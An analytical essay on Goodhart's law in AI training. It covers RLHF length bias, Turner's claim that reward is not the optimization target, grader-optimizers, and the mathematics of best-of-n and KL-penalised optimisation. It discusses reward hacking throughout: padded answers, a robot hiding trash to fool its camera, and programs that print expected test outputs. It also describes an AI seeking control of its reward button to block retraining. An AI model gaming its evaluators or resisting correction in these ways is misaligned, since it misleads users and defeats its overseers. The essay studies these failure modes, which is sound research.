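# Goodhart's Law and Trained AI Systems That Do Not Maximize Their Reward

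## Goodhart's law, imperfect scores and systems trained on them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people start optimizing for it. It comes from monetary economics and is now also used in public policy and machine learning, where developers routinely train systems against a score that only approximates what they want. Many arguments that advanced AI could go badly wrong start from this gap. A common objection is that trained systems do not generally try to maximize their score.

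### An assistant that learned to write long answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows the gap on a small scale in a question-answering experiment. The researchers started with a public dataset in which human raters had picked the better of two answers to the same open-ended question. The raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, 55.7% of the time. The researchers used these judgements to train a scoring network, then trained a language model to write answers that the network scored highly. The model's average answer grew from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230.

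To find where the extra score came from, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the model before and after training within each bin. The score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bins. By this measure, 98% of the improvement came from longer answers. This figure is uncertain because answers from before and after training overlapped little in length. In a gentler training run, where lengths overlapped more, features other than length accounted for only about 15% of the gain.

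The *true objective* is what the people training a system want from it, here good answers. People can't check every answer by hand during training, so developers use a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective. The proxy in this case was a *reward model*, a network trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people prefer. The language model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that gives each input a probability distribution over outputs. An *exploit* is a behaviour whose proxy score is higher than its worth under the true objective. Padding is an exploit when the added words raise the score without helping the reader.

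Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may simply be more informative, and their policy, which wrote longer answers, beat the model it was trained from in 58% of comparisons. But the judges were language models, not people, and may also have favored longer answers. A policy rewarded only for approaching a target length won 56%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training turned a slight bias toward length in the data into the main thing the policy learned, but much weaker evidence that the answers got worse.

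The amplification of the raters' preference for longer answers began in the reward model. The model learned almost nothing from most of the comparisons, and its confidence on them stayed near zero. The pairs it did learn were mostly easy ones in which the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. Among several answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that raters favor longer answers because complex answers are hard to judge and length looks like thoroughness.

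Developers have since tried to remove this bias toward length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded to nearly 480 words. An older model gave the padded answers a clear advantage. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias, penalized padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

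### How training on human feedback works

The procedure behind these examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the steps in detail. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially the same loop.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3, a language model that had previously only learned to continue text, to imitate these answers. The resulting model was the starting policy for further training.

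A contractor then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives up to 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contained a good deal of disagreement before any network was trained on it.

The reward model learns from these pairs. It gives each answer a single number r, and training adjusts the network until the numbers predict the human choices as well as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

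P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only differences between scores affect these predictions, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes none of them. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*, many scoring rules can also fit the same comparisons equally well. The comparisons therefore may not show whether raters liked an answer for its length or for the facts that made it long.

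In the next stage, the policy answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights. This makes answers that scored better than expected more probable and answers that scored worse less probable. No person rates the answers at this stage. PPO is a *model-free policy-gradient* method, meaning it changes the policy directly from sampled results, without building a model of how the world responds to actions.

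Left alone, this loop can carry the policy into *overoptimization*, the stage at which the proxy still rises while the true objective falls. The InstructGPT researchers therefore charged the policy for moving away from its starting point. Leaving aside an optional term that keeps up general language skills, training maximizes

average of r − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where β sets the price of movement. *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved. For each answer the new policy writes, divide the answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the natural logarithm, and average over the new policy's answers. The result is in units called nats, and it is zero if nothing has changed.

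In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI researchers use KL divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place. If someone keeps only outputs from a set that the starting policy hits with probability p, the divergence is −ln p. Keeping one output in ten gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, and keeping about one in 22,000 gives 10 nats. On tasks such as summarization, the researchers could typically reach around 10 nats by reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

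The value of β matters a great deal, because the best policy under this formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a policy gives a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the long one a single point higher. With β at 0.5, the long answer rises to 45%, at a divergence of 0.41 nats. With β at 0.25, it rises to 86%, at 1.6 nats. The calculation is the same whether or not the long answer deserved the extra point. KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a move of the same size could make answers more accurate or just add padding.

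When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, answers averaged 120 tokens, down from 230 in the ordinary run but still above the starting average of 100. These answers scored somewhat lower with the simulated judges than the ordinary run's did.

Another obvious repair is to correct the score. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for every token while training a small language model, and its answers became shorter. But the model also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped, though its multiple-choice results held steady. Neither confidence nor accuracy had changed in training without the length penalty, so the penalty was responsible. This was one model of 3 billion parameters, and others may not show the same trade-off. Still, when the penalty closed off one route to a high score, training reinforced another. This illustrates *training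 pressure*, the tendency of training or selection to make higher-scoring behaviour more frequent, whatever the policy itself aims at.

### Goodhart's wording and four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law began as what Charles Goodhart called a "throwaway remark" in a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. He was discussing central banks' then new policy of setting targets for the money supply, and suggested that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..."

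The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", but Goodhart's own concern was narrower. *What is Goodhart's Law?*, by the economist Steele (1999), explains that the regularities he had in mind can be genuine but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A government that bases its decisions on such a regularity may change the conditions it depends on. The parallel with a reward model is fairly close. Its scores may predict human preferences well for the answers that the starting policy writes, but training then produces a policy that writes different ones.

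*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. The top-rated answer out of a hundred is probably good, but it probably also had a generous rater. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. If the goal and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

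*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy leads to cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so readings near the top of the scale don't predict storm damage the way lower readings do. The answers in Singhal and colleagues' question-answering data averaged 169 tokens, so a reward model trained on them has little basis for scoring a 1,000-token answer.

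*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy in a way that bypasses whatever connected it to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise test scores by altering them, but students learn nothing from this. Similarly, well-informed answers are often long, but padding an answer does not make it better informed.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when another agent with its own goals responds to the proxy. The standard example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. It supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward, and Manheim and Garrabrant don't present this history as established.

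The variants often occur together, and a long answer could involve the first three at once. Those three can occur whenever a person or procedure chooses by the proxy or acts on it, even if nothing involved wants a high score. The cobra story, by contrast, depends on breeders who knew about the bounty and wanted the money. Comparing a trained system to the breeders therefore requires the extra assumption that the system wants a high score.

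### Turner's claim about reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, disputed that premise in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward shapes a policy but does not generally become the policy's goal. When an action earns reward, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends. The pleasure reinforces the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the shop is nearby or that seeing friends will be fun. It reinforces thoughts about pleasure only if they also helped bring the meal about.

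Turner then imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Training builds up computations for recognizing trash and carrying it to the can. The system may later understand fully that the button drives its training, but Turner sees no reason why it should then seize the button, because nothing in its history has strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. He also rejects the inference that a system selected for reward therefore aims at reward.

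His definition of a *reward optimizer* requires more than getting a lot of reward. The system must also reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The definition depends on this choice, so the system need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to obtain it. The 230-token answers don't show whether the policy that learned to write them is a reward optimizer. It may have acquired a habit of writing at length, or it may be tracking what the reward model scores highly, and either policy would produce the same text on ordinary questions.

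People who cite Turner's claim often omit its limits. In a September 2023 note, he restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which covers PPO and REINFORCE, and therefore standard RLHF. This excludes, for example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that Turner accepts would maximize reward, since it is defined to do so. He separately addressed theorems that say some learning algorithms must, under certain conditions, arrive at the reward-maximizing policy. He replied that those conditions fail in practice because no realistic system tries everything, just as nobody has to try cocaine to find out how rewarding it is. He also admitted that he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, and in 2025 he made a concession on that point.

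The essay supports its argument about mechanism with analogies and reports no experiments. Turner grants that some people do value reward for its own sake, that reward can become an agent's goal, and that the outcome may depend on the algorithm. He concludes that reward-seeking is not the default and that anyone who assumes it should explain how it would arise. It seems right to me to ask for that explanation, but a prediction that any particular system won't seek reward still needs testing.

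An early commenter on the essay agreed that learned policies are probably not purely optimizers of anything, but observed that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. If long answers score well, training will tend to produce a policy that writes them, whether or not the policy aims for a high score. Turner could therefore be right that trained systems don't seek reward, and developers could still end up with padded answers. This leaves open whether a Goodhart argument requires a policy that pursues the proxy or only training that favours it.

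## Finding what an argument assumes is doing the optimizing

Every Goodhart argument assumes that something pushes the proxy upward. Writers often leave this vague by saying that "optimization pressure" breaks the measure without saying what applies the pressure. A reader can identify the assumed optimizer by writing the argument as numbered premises, giving each verb a subject, and marking the premise in which a subject optimizes.

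In a trained system, three things could be doing the optimizing. The policy may compare actions as it runs and choose the one it predicts will score best, which is *run-time search*. The training process may do the optimizing, through training pressure. Or the developers may do it, by changing the reward, the data or the settings and rerunning training until the scores rise. An argument may rely on more than one of these, but evidence for one isn't evidence for another. For example, a log in which the score climbs for a week shows that training raised the score, but the policy may still have no representation of it.

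### Two versions of the argument

Suppose a developer trains a household robot to pick up trash and rewards it when the floor looks clear on camera. The robot could exploit this reward by pushing trash under the sofa. Someone who worries that the robot will end up hiding trash could be making either of two arguments.

| Premise | Run-time version | Training-pressure version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The camera scores some behaviour above its worth. | The camera scores some behaviour above its worth. |
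| 2 (the optimizer) | While acting, the robot searches for the action that the camera would score highest. | Training makes behaviour that the camera scores highly more frequent. |
| 3 | A wide enough search finds actions that fool the camera. | During training the robot sometimes does something that fools the camera, and this scores better than its usual behaviour. |
| Conclusion | The robot fools the camera, including in ways that never came up in training. | The robot fools the camera more and more often, in ways it tried during training and in similar situations. |

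The run-time version has a more demanding second premise and a more alarming conclusion, which is that the robot may use a new exploit the first time one becomes available. The training-pressure version depends on what happened during training, which developers can partly check by looking at the robot's behaviour. If the robot never pushed anything under a sofa during training, there was no such behaviour to reinforce.

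The versions also behave differently when the developer replaces the camera with a better one and stops training. A robot that searches for high scores and knows about the new camera would look for flaws in it, while a robot with a sofa habit would keep using the sofa even though this no longer scores well.

Turner disputes the run-time version of the argument, but in the same essay he accepts a small case of the training-pressure version. He agrees that if an AI happened to hit its own reward button while exploring early in training, it would become more likely to hit the button again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can model the effects of pressing it.

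### Does selection for reward produce an aim at reward?

Run-time arguments often infer their second premise, that the trained system aims at reward, from the premise that training selects for reward. Turner offers evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. Yet it produced humans, who mostly don't try to maximize that number and often use contraception.

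One counterexample shows that the inference is invalid, but not that its conclusion is false. Turner writes that even if reinforcement learning did turn out to produce reward optimizers, the selection argument would be too weak to establish this by itself. So it doesn't help much to object that evolution is a poor model of gradient descent. The two do differ, for instance because gradient descent adjusts the policy's own weights while evolution adjusts genomes that then build brains. But anyone who relies on such a difference still has to explain how it makes a policy aim at reward.

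Turner's other argument explains why the inference fails. Suppose that during training an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. A policy that aims at reward, one that heads for the goal and one that approaches red things all earn the same reward in every episode, so training selects for all three equally. It selects just as strongly for anything else that always accompanies reward, and many things usually do. Something other than reward must decide between the tied policies, such as what the network could already compute before training.

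Suppose that in 95 of every 100 training episodes, the robot can clear the floor only by putting the trash in the bin. In the other five, the bin is full, and the robot can earn the reward only by shoving the trash under the sofa. An honest robot, which only ever uses the bin, collects 95 rewards. A robot that also has a habit of using the sofa when the bin is full collects 100, and so does a robot that works out what the camera would reward. Training therefore favours both of these over the honest robot, but because they earn the same reward, the scores alone don't favour the calculating robot over the one with the habit.

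This is why Turner's argument rules out a quick inference to the run-time version but does not refute the training-pressure version. If reward and task diverge during training, and the policy tries a behaviour that exploits the difference to score higher, training makes that behaviour more frequent. Anyone can check this numerically with policies that have no aims. If reward and task never diverge during training, this argument gives no reason to expect an exploit, and a critic would have to argue from how the policy generalizes to new situations.

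The run-time premise could still be true for other reasons. Turner considers broad training on tasks ranging from solving mazes to writing sonnets. All the tasks might reinforce computations concerned with reward, while only the mazes reinforce maze-solving habits. He adds that such training selects equally strongly for policies that just do each rewarded activity, so this is a possible mechanism but doesn't prove the premise.

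His 2025 concession about pretrained language models matters more for current systems. In 2022 he had asked why an agent early in training would think about reward at all. An agent that puts away trash in a blue room could just as well think about blue walls, he argued, and nobody expects training to make it obsessed with those. He later wrote that he hadn't understood that pretraining would make thoughts about reward available early on, and that RLHF may well reinforce them. A model pretrained on a lot of text about tests and graders already has the concept of a score. That makes the run-time premise more plausible than it was for an agent that starts from nothing, but whether a given model aims at its score still has to be tested on that model.

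Turner also expected a capable system to resist becoming a reward optimizer. He argued that training is likely to produce a system that cares about something that usually accompanies reward, such as getting trash into bins, before it produces one that cares about reward itself. If that system understands its own training, it can predict that pressing the reward button would turn it into a button-presser that neglects trash, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, pointed out that the system might still want control of the button, to prevent anyone from training its present aims away. It would then be seeking power rather than reward, and a Goodhart argument about the reward would misdescribe its behavior.

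### The developers' search for higher scores

One reply to Turner accepts a narrower form of his claim, that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily give a system that acts to maximize the reward function. It adds that the researchers who design reinforcement learning algorithms do pursue reward. They try to build systems that score highly, but they also want training to use little computing power and data. And they want one method to work in many domains, if possible with a single trained system that needs no retraining.

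On this basis, the reply tentatively predicts that a policy trained with Dreamer to find cheese in a maze would look more like a reward maximizer than the policies in earlier maze research. Dreamer is a general reinforcement learning method whose developers worked hard to make it effective, while the maze researchers needed only an algorithm good enough to produce policies to study. The reply reports no test of this prediction. A better algorithm could produce just a more reliable cheese-finder, which would earn the same reward as a reward maximizer, so a test would need a maze where reaching the cheese and earning the reward require different actions.

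An argument that treats developers as the optimizer has a different weak point from the other versions, because developers know what the task is for. Unlike a weight update, they can read the outputs and discard a run that scored well by cheating. The argument must therefore assume that they don't notice the cheating, or that they notice and ship the system anyway. But developers also apply optimization pressure that the usual measurements don't capture. For example, if they abandoned twenty runs because of lower scores, the KL divergence between the final policy and its starting policy doesn't reflect that selection.

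The same reply includes a thought experiment that complicates the simple claim that a system does not seek reward. Alien scientists train a captive human to complete sentences in their language. After each wrong answer, they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely next time. A careless instructor leaves the answer key in view. The captive cares about high marks only because they bring the surgery to an end sooner, and so copies from the key, perhaps with a deliberate mistake now and then.

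A policy like the captive would search for high scores at run time without valuing them for their own sake, and the run-time version of the argument depends only on that search. Rejecting its second premise therefore requires showing both that a system doesn't value reward for its own sake and that it has no other reason to want a good score.

### Which variants fit which optimizer

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four variants of Goodhart's Law, and only the adversarial one requires another agent with its own goals. The causal variant requires an intervention, not just selection, but it can occur even when everyone understands the situation perfectly.

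Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial cases further, in a way that bears directly on trained systems. In a cobra effect, the party in charge offers an incentive. They model this by adding the measure to the agent's goal:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + the measure

This assumption is reasonable for a cobra breeder who is paid per cobra, but Turner disputes it for a policy and its reward. In the case called adversarial misalignment, the agent keeps its original goal and exploits its knowledge of how the other party will choose. The captive with the answer key is an example.

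The table applies the four variants to the three possible optimizers.

| Variant | The policy's run-time search | The training process | The developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Makes sense. The plan that looks best out of many is probably overrated. | Makes sense. Training reinforces answers that scored well partly through errors in the proxy. | Makes sense. The best-scoring run out of twenty probably also had some luck. |
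| Extremal | Makes sense. A wide search reaches actions unlike any in the proxy's data. | Makes sense. Training moves the policy toward outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. | Makes sense. Repeated changes push scores into a range where nobody has compared them with the task. |
| Causal | Makes sense. The policy can pick an action that changes the score and nothing else. | Makes sense if the policy happens on such an action during training. | Makes sense. Training on the test questions raises a test score without the ability behind it. |
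| Adversarial | Makes sense, with the policy as the other agent. | Does not make sense. Weight updates have no goals. | Makes sense when someone else sets the measure, such as a customer who buys by test score. |

Casual arguments often apply the cobra story to the training process, where it does not make sense. The story applies to run-time search.

### Turner's case against systems that search for highly rated plans

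Turner thinks the run-time version is correct for one class of system. In a series of posts in late 2022, he argued against building an AI whose main motive is to find plans that an evaluator will rate highly. He calls such a system a *grader-optimizer*. The evaluator could be a reward model, a simulated human judge or a calculation inside the AI itself.

*Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* gives the example of a mother whose son goofs off at school. She can make him care about working hard, or she can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. If he cares about her evaluation, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her. As he gets smarter he can think of more plans, and she must rate all of them correctly, because he will pick whichever she overrates most. A son who cares about working hard may also misjudge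 a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans he would misjudge.

The statistical part of this is regressional Goodhart under another name, the *optimizer's curse*, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. Turner grants that no decision-maker escapes the curse entirely, but he holds that its strength varies enormously. A person who chooses among three research projects while in a bad mood may make a small error and pick the wrong one. An AI that searches all possible plans for the highest rating is looking for the largest possible error. Turner's personal estimates, which no experiment supports, are about a 95% chance that developers won't train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent AI, and about 90% even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the AI. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading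 "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

He states explicitly that this claim is about what a system is trying to do, and that rewarding a system during training does not make it a grader-optimizer. A person who considers five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't a grader-optimizer either, unless their goal is to find the most highly rated plan.

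Turner's alternative is a system with values, which he defines as influences on decisions that past reinforcement has built up. Someone's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy on sight or planning a trip to get some when hungry. A person who lost a few of these would still like candy. Turner concludes that values needn't be perfect in the way a grader-optimizer's evaluator must be, because they guide the search and are not what the search tries to maximize.

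John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had argued for a much stricter standard. He holds that proxies that seem approximately fine break down under enough optimization, so alignment requires a "True Name", a mathematical formulation of the goal that holds up under that optimization. Turner replies that he likes candy even though nothing in his brain computes such a formula for it. This is a fair reply to the claim that caring about something requires an exploit-proof definition of it. It is less reassuring about an AI, because the outcome for people depends on which dispositions training gave the AI.

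The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pressed that point in the comments on Turner's post. He agreed that a system with good values would avoid the problem, but asked how anyone would produce one. He asked why the mother wouldn't end up with an "almost-value-child", who values challenges, enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. In a similar example from Shah, a developer training an AI to make diamonds mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards it, and the AI may come to value pictures of diamonds. Turner's point about missing dispositions doesn't help here, because training has added a wrong disposition.

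In the table of premises, Shah's objection moves from the run-time column to the training-pressure column, because the developer makes the mistake and training amplifies it before the system has any settled values to protect. Turner's account of a diamond-making AI that avoids fooling itself assumes that early training went as he describes. His posts give a good reason not to build grader-optimizers, but they don't show that training on a flawed score produces the intended values.

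Shah also questioned whether the distinction was sound. Turner had sketched a program for his preferred kind of agent. It starts with an empty plan, generates five modifications, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps a change if the predicted outcome contains more diamonds. To Shah this looked like an ordinary search for whatever an evaluator rates highly. Turner answered that an agent can use an evaluator without being a grader-optimizer, whose main motive is to get high evaluations. He admitted that he had remained somewhat confused about the exact boundary between the two.

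Both men agreed that the program would reject a plan to hack its own diamond-evaluator, because the predicted outcome of that plan contains few diamonds. A program that ranked plans by the evaluator's future output would accept it. So the premise about run-time search should state which quantity the search compares. For example, a robot has a reason to fool its camera if it picks the action that it predicts the camera will score highest, but not if it picks the action that it predicts will leave the least trash.

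Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that Turner had only moved the conflict out of view. A programmer wants diamonds as the programmer understands them, while the AI pursues diamonds as the AI understands them, so an unexpected way to make a lot of "diamonds" is a good idea to the AI and an exploit to the programmer. Turner replied to a similar objection that a child who prefers mocha isn't searching for ways to depart from a parent's taste for latte. That seems right about the child's motives, but Byrnes's point still holds, because a powerful system whose goals differ from its programmer's can do harm without looking for the difference.

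Another commenter thought that Turner had described only immature agents. In this view, a young system acts on scattered dispositions, but a reflective one studies them, works out what they were for, and turns them into an explicit goal to maximize. For example, someone with a learned fear of spiders may accept a bet to sleep in an abandoned house because they don't think of spiders when considering it, while someone who knows "I avoid spiders" as a rule would check the plan for them. The commenter expected Goodhart's law to apply again once the system pursues a summary of its values that leaves something out.

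Another commenter doubted that minds contain a separate planner that could take over in this way, and noted that people who become more reflective seldom discard their early attachments. Neither side had data on AI systems. A policy that does not search for high scores when training ends might start to search for something similar later, and an argument that relies on this change should state it as a separate premise.

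### When the optimizer changes between premises

The usual mistake in Goodhart arguments is to switch optimizers halfway. One such argument says that training optimizes the policy for reward, that powerful optimizers find strange solutions nobody intended, and that the policy will therefore find strange ways to get reward. Each step sounds reasonable on its own, but the optimizer is training in the first step and the policy in the last. The switch is easy to miss because the middle step is about optimizers in general.

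Evidence about one kind of optimizer can also be used to support claims about another. Wentworth illustrated his general claim about optimization pressure with failures of Soviet central planning, and one reader observed that these look like adversarial cases. Factory managers knew their targets and had their own reasons to meet them on paper. Such cases are good evidence about measures when people with their own goals respond to them, but weaker evidence about a weight update, which has no goals.

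People also make the opposite switch when they establish that a policy doesn't aim at its reward and infer that a flaw in the reward won't matter. Turner's essay doesn't support that inference. He considers reasoning that starts from reward-optimizing systems suspect until something else supports it, but this counts only against run-time arguments. He still recommends thinking about which policies training would select to identify possible failures, and then asking whether each could arise by a plausible mechanism.

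*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR.AI, contains an argument that repays this treatment. It concerns a main system and a "helper", a second system that takes part in training or checking the main one. A reward model is a helper in this sense. With the subjects filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The helper rates some bad outputs highly.
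2. Either (a) the helper supplies the signal that trains the main system, or (b) the main system has situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances, including that a helper is judging it.
3. So the main system is more likely to exploit the helper.
4. The more capable the main system is, and the more computing power it has for developing an exploit, the more likely it is to succeed.

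The second premise includes two possible optimizers. Under (a), the optimizer is the training process. The argument then requires only that the main system sometimes produces one of the overrated outputs during training, and that this output scores better than the alternatives. The main system doesn't have to know that the helper exists.

Under (b), the optimizer is the main system's own search, and the argument needs the further premise that the system wants high scores, or wants something that high scores would bring, as the captive did. Without that premise, a robot could know that a camera scores it and still go on carrying trash to the bin. The gap is easy to overlook because the original wording describes both routes as ways in which the main system is more likely to exploit the helper.

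The fourth premise fits (b) directly, since a system that plans an exploit can use more computing power to plan a better one. Under (a), the relevant resource is the number of attempts and updates during training. Someone who uses (a) to defend the third premise, then cites the system's planning ability as grounds for predicting that it will invent a new exploit after training, has switched from one optimizer to the other. With that corrected, the passage contains two separate arguments. The argument based on training is complete once someone shows that exploits turn up during training, while the one based on the system's awareness still needs evidence about what the system wants.

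Both arguments leave out the developers' role in selecting networks. According to the FAR.AI post, exploitation is less likely when the optimization process has a goal largely independent of the helper's output. Its example is an interpretability tool that examines a network's internal workings to check whether the network has begun to run its own optimization process. If the tool's reports never enter the reward, training does not directly favour networks that evade detection. But if the developers discard every network that the tool flags and train again until it flags nothing, they are selecting for networks that pass, and some of those will pass because the tool missed the problem.

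## How selection exploits a flawed score without any system aiming at it

Developers who discard networks until one passes a check are selecting by a score, and selection can favour an exploit even when nothing involved aims for a high score. The clearest example is *best-of-n*, in which a developer draws n outputs from a language model for the same prompt, scores each with the proxy, and returns the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change, and the model needs no information about the scorer, which someone could build years later. If the developer switches to a scorer with a different flaw, the selected outputs will exploit that flaw instead, provided the model sometimes produces outputs that do.

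### A rare exploit in best-of-n

Suppose a model writes computer programs, and one in 1,000 just prints the expected test answers. If the scorer always ranks this exploit above the model's other programs, best-of-n returns it if at least one of the n programs is an exploit, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n.

| Draws (n) | Chance that selection returns the exploit | KL divergence by the usual formula |
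|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 nats |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 nats |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 nats |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 7.5 nats |
| 60,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 nats |

A developer who read 100 ordinary outputs from this model would have a 90% chance of seeing no exploit. With best-of-1,000 sampling, most of the answers users received would be exploits.

The last column uses the formula

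KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, we assign each output a rank u, the fraction of the model's outputs that score no higher. An ordinary draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability density at rank u by n × u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs gives the formula. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used it to place their best-of-n experiments, which had up to 60,000 draws, on a scale of nats.

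Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. In their example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the developer takes more draws. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that n draws seldom contain the same one twice, which is more plausible for long answers than for yes-or-no answers.

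The calculation for the rare exploit also depends on the exploit scoring higher than every other output. Beirami and colleagues give the general rule that the chance of returning an output is the probability that all n draws score no higher than it, minus the probability that all n score strictly lower. If 1% of the model's outputs outscored the exploit, best-of-100 would return it 3.5% of the time, but best-of-1,000 would return it only about 0.003% of the time, because the draws would almost always include a better-scoring output. More draws favour whatever the scorer ranks highest, which may not be an exploit.

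The model and the selection step together do search for high scores, but the selection step only compares finished outputs by a single number. It has no information about the tests or about why one program beat another, and it can't return anything the model didn't write. Wahi (2026) makes the general point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimizer need not represent an evaluator's weakness to exploit it, because keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on outputs that benefit from the weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* is less careful. It attributes the amplification of a proxy's errors to search pressure "exerted by powerful policies" in one passage and to the training methods in another, but best-of-n amplifies those errors with a policy that exerts no pressure.

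### Repeated selection as a form of training

Best-of-n does not change the model, so a developer who returns to drawing single outputs will again get one exploit in 1,000. But developers can also train the model to imitate the selected outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2.

Suppose the imitation is perfect and the developer selects the best of 16 each time. After one round, the model produces the exploit in 1.6% of its outputs. The second round raises the rate to 23%, and the third raises it to 98%. The rate grows because each round draws from a model that the previous round has already shifted toward the exploit. Three rounds have the same effect as a single best-of-4,096 selection, though no round compares more than 16 outputs per prompt. Real imitation is imperfect, so the rates would differ.

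### Where training with a KL penalty leads

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the best policy under RLHF's KL penalty. This policy gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the output's score and β is the weight of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same rule applies whether the score comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

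A short proof, along the lines of one in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), starts by writing π₀(y) for the starting probability of output y and r(y) for its score, and defining a target policy:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β × ln Z

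Now substitute this expression for r into the quantity that training maximizes. The terms in π₀ cancel, and for any policy π what remains is

average of r − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

Suppose the program-writing model starts with the same exploit at 0.1%, the exploit scores 1, every other output scores 0, and β is 0.1. The exploit's weight grows by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000. The relative weights are then 0.001 × 22,026 ≈ 22.03 for the exploit and 0.999 for everything else, so the optimal policy uses the exploit 96% of the time. That policy is 6.4 nats from the starting policy, so its penalty is 0.64, which is less than its average score of 0.96.

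The optimal policy uses the exploit only 0.27% of the time at β = 1, 13% of the time at β = 0.2, and more than half the time once β falls below about 0.145.

This reweighting depends on the size of the scores, whereas best-of-n uses only their order. If the exploit scored 0.01 higher than the other outputs instead of 1 higher, best-of-1,000 would still return it 63% of the time, but the optimum at β = 0.1 would produce it only 0.11% of the time.

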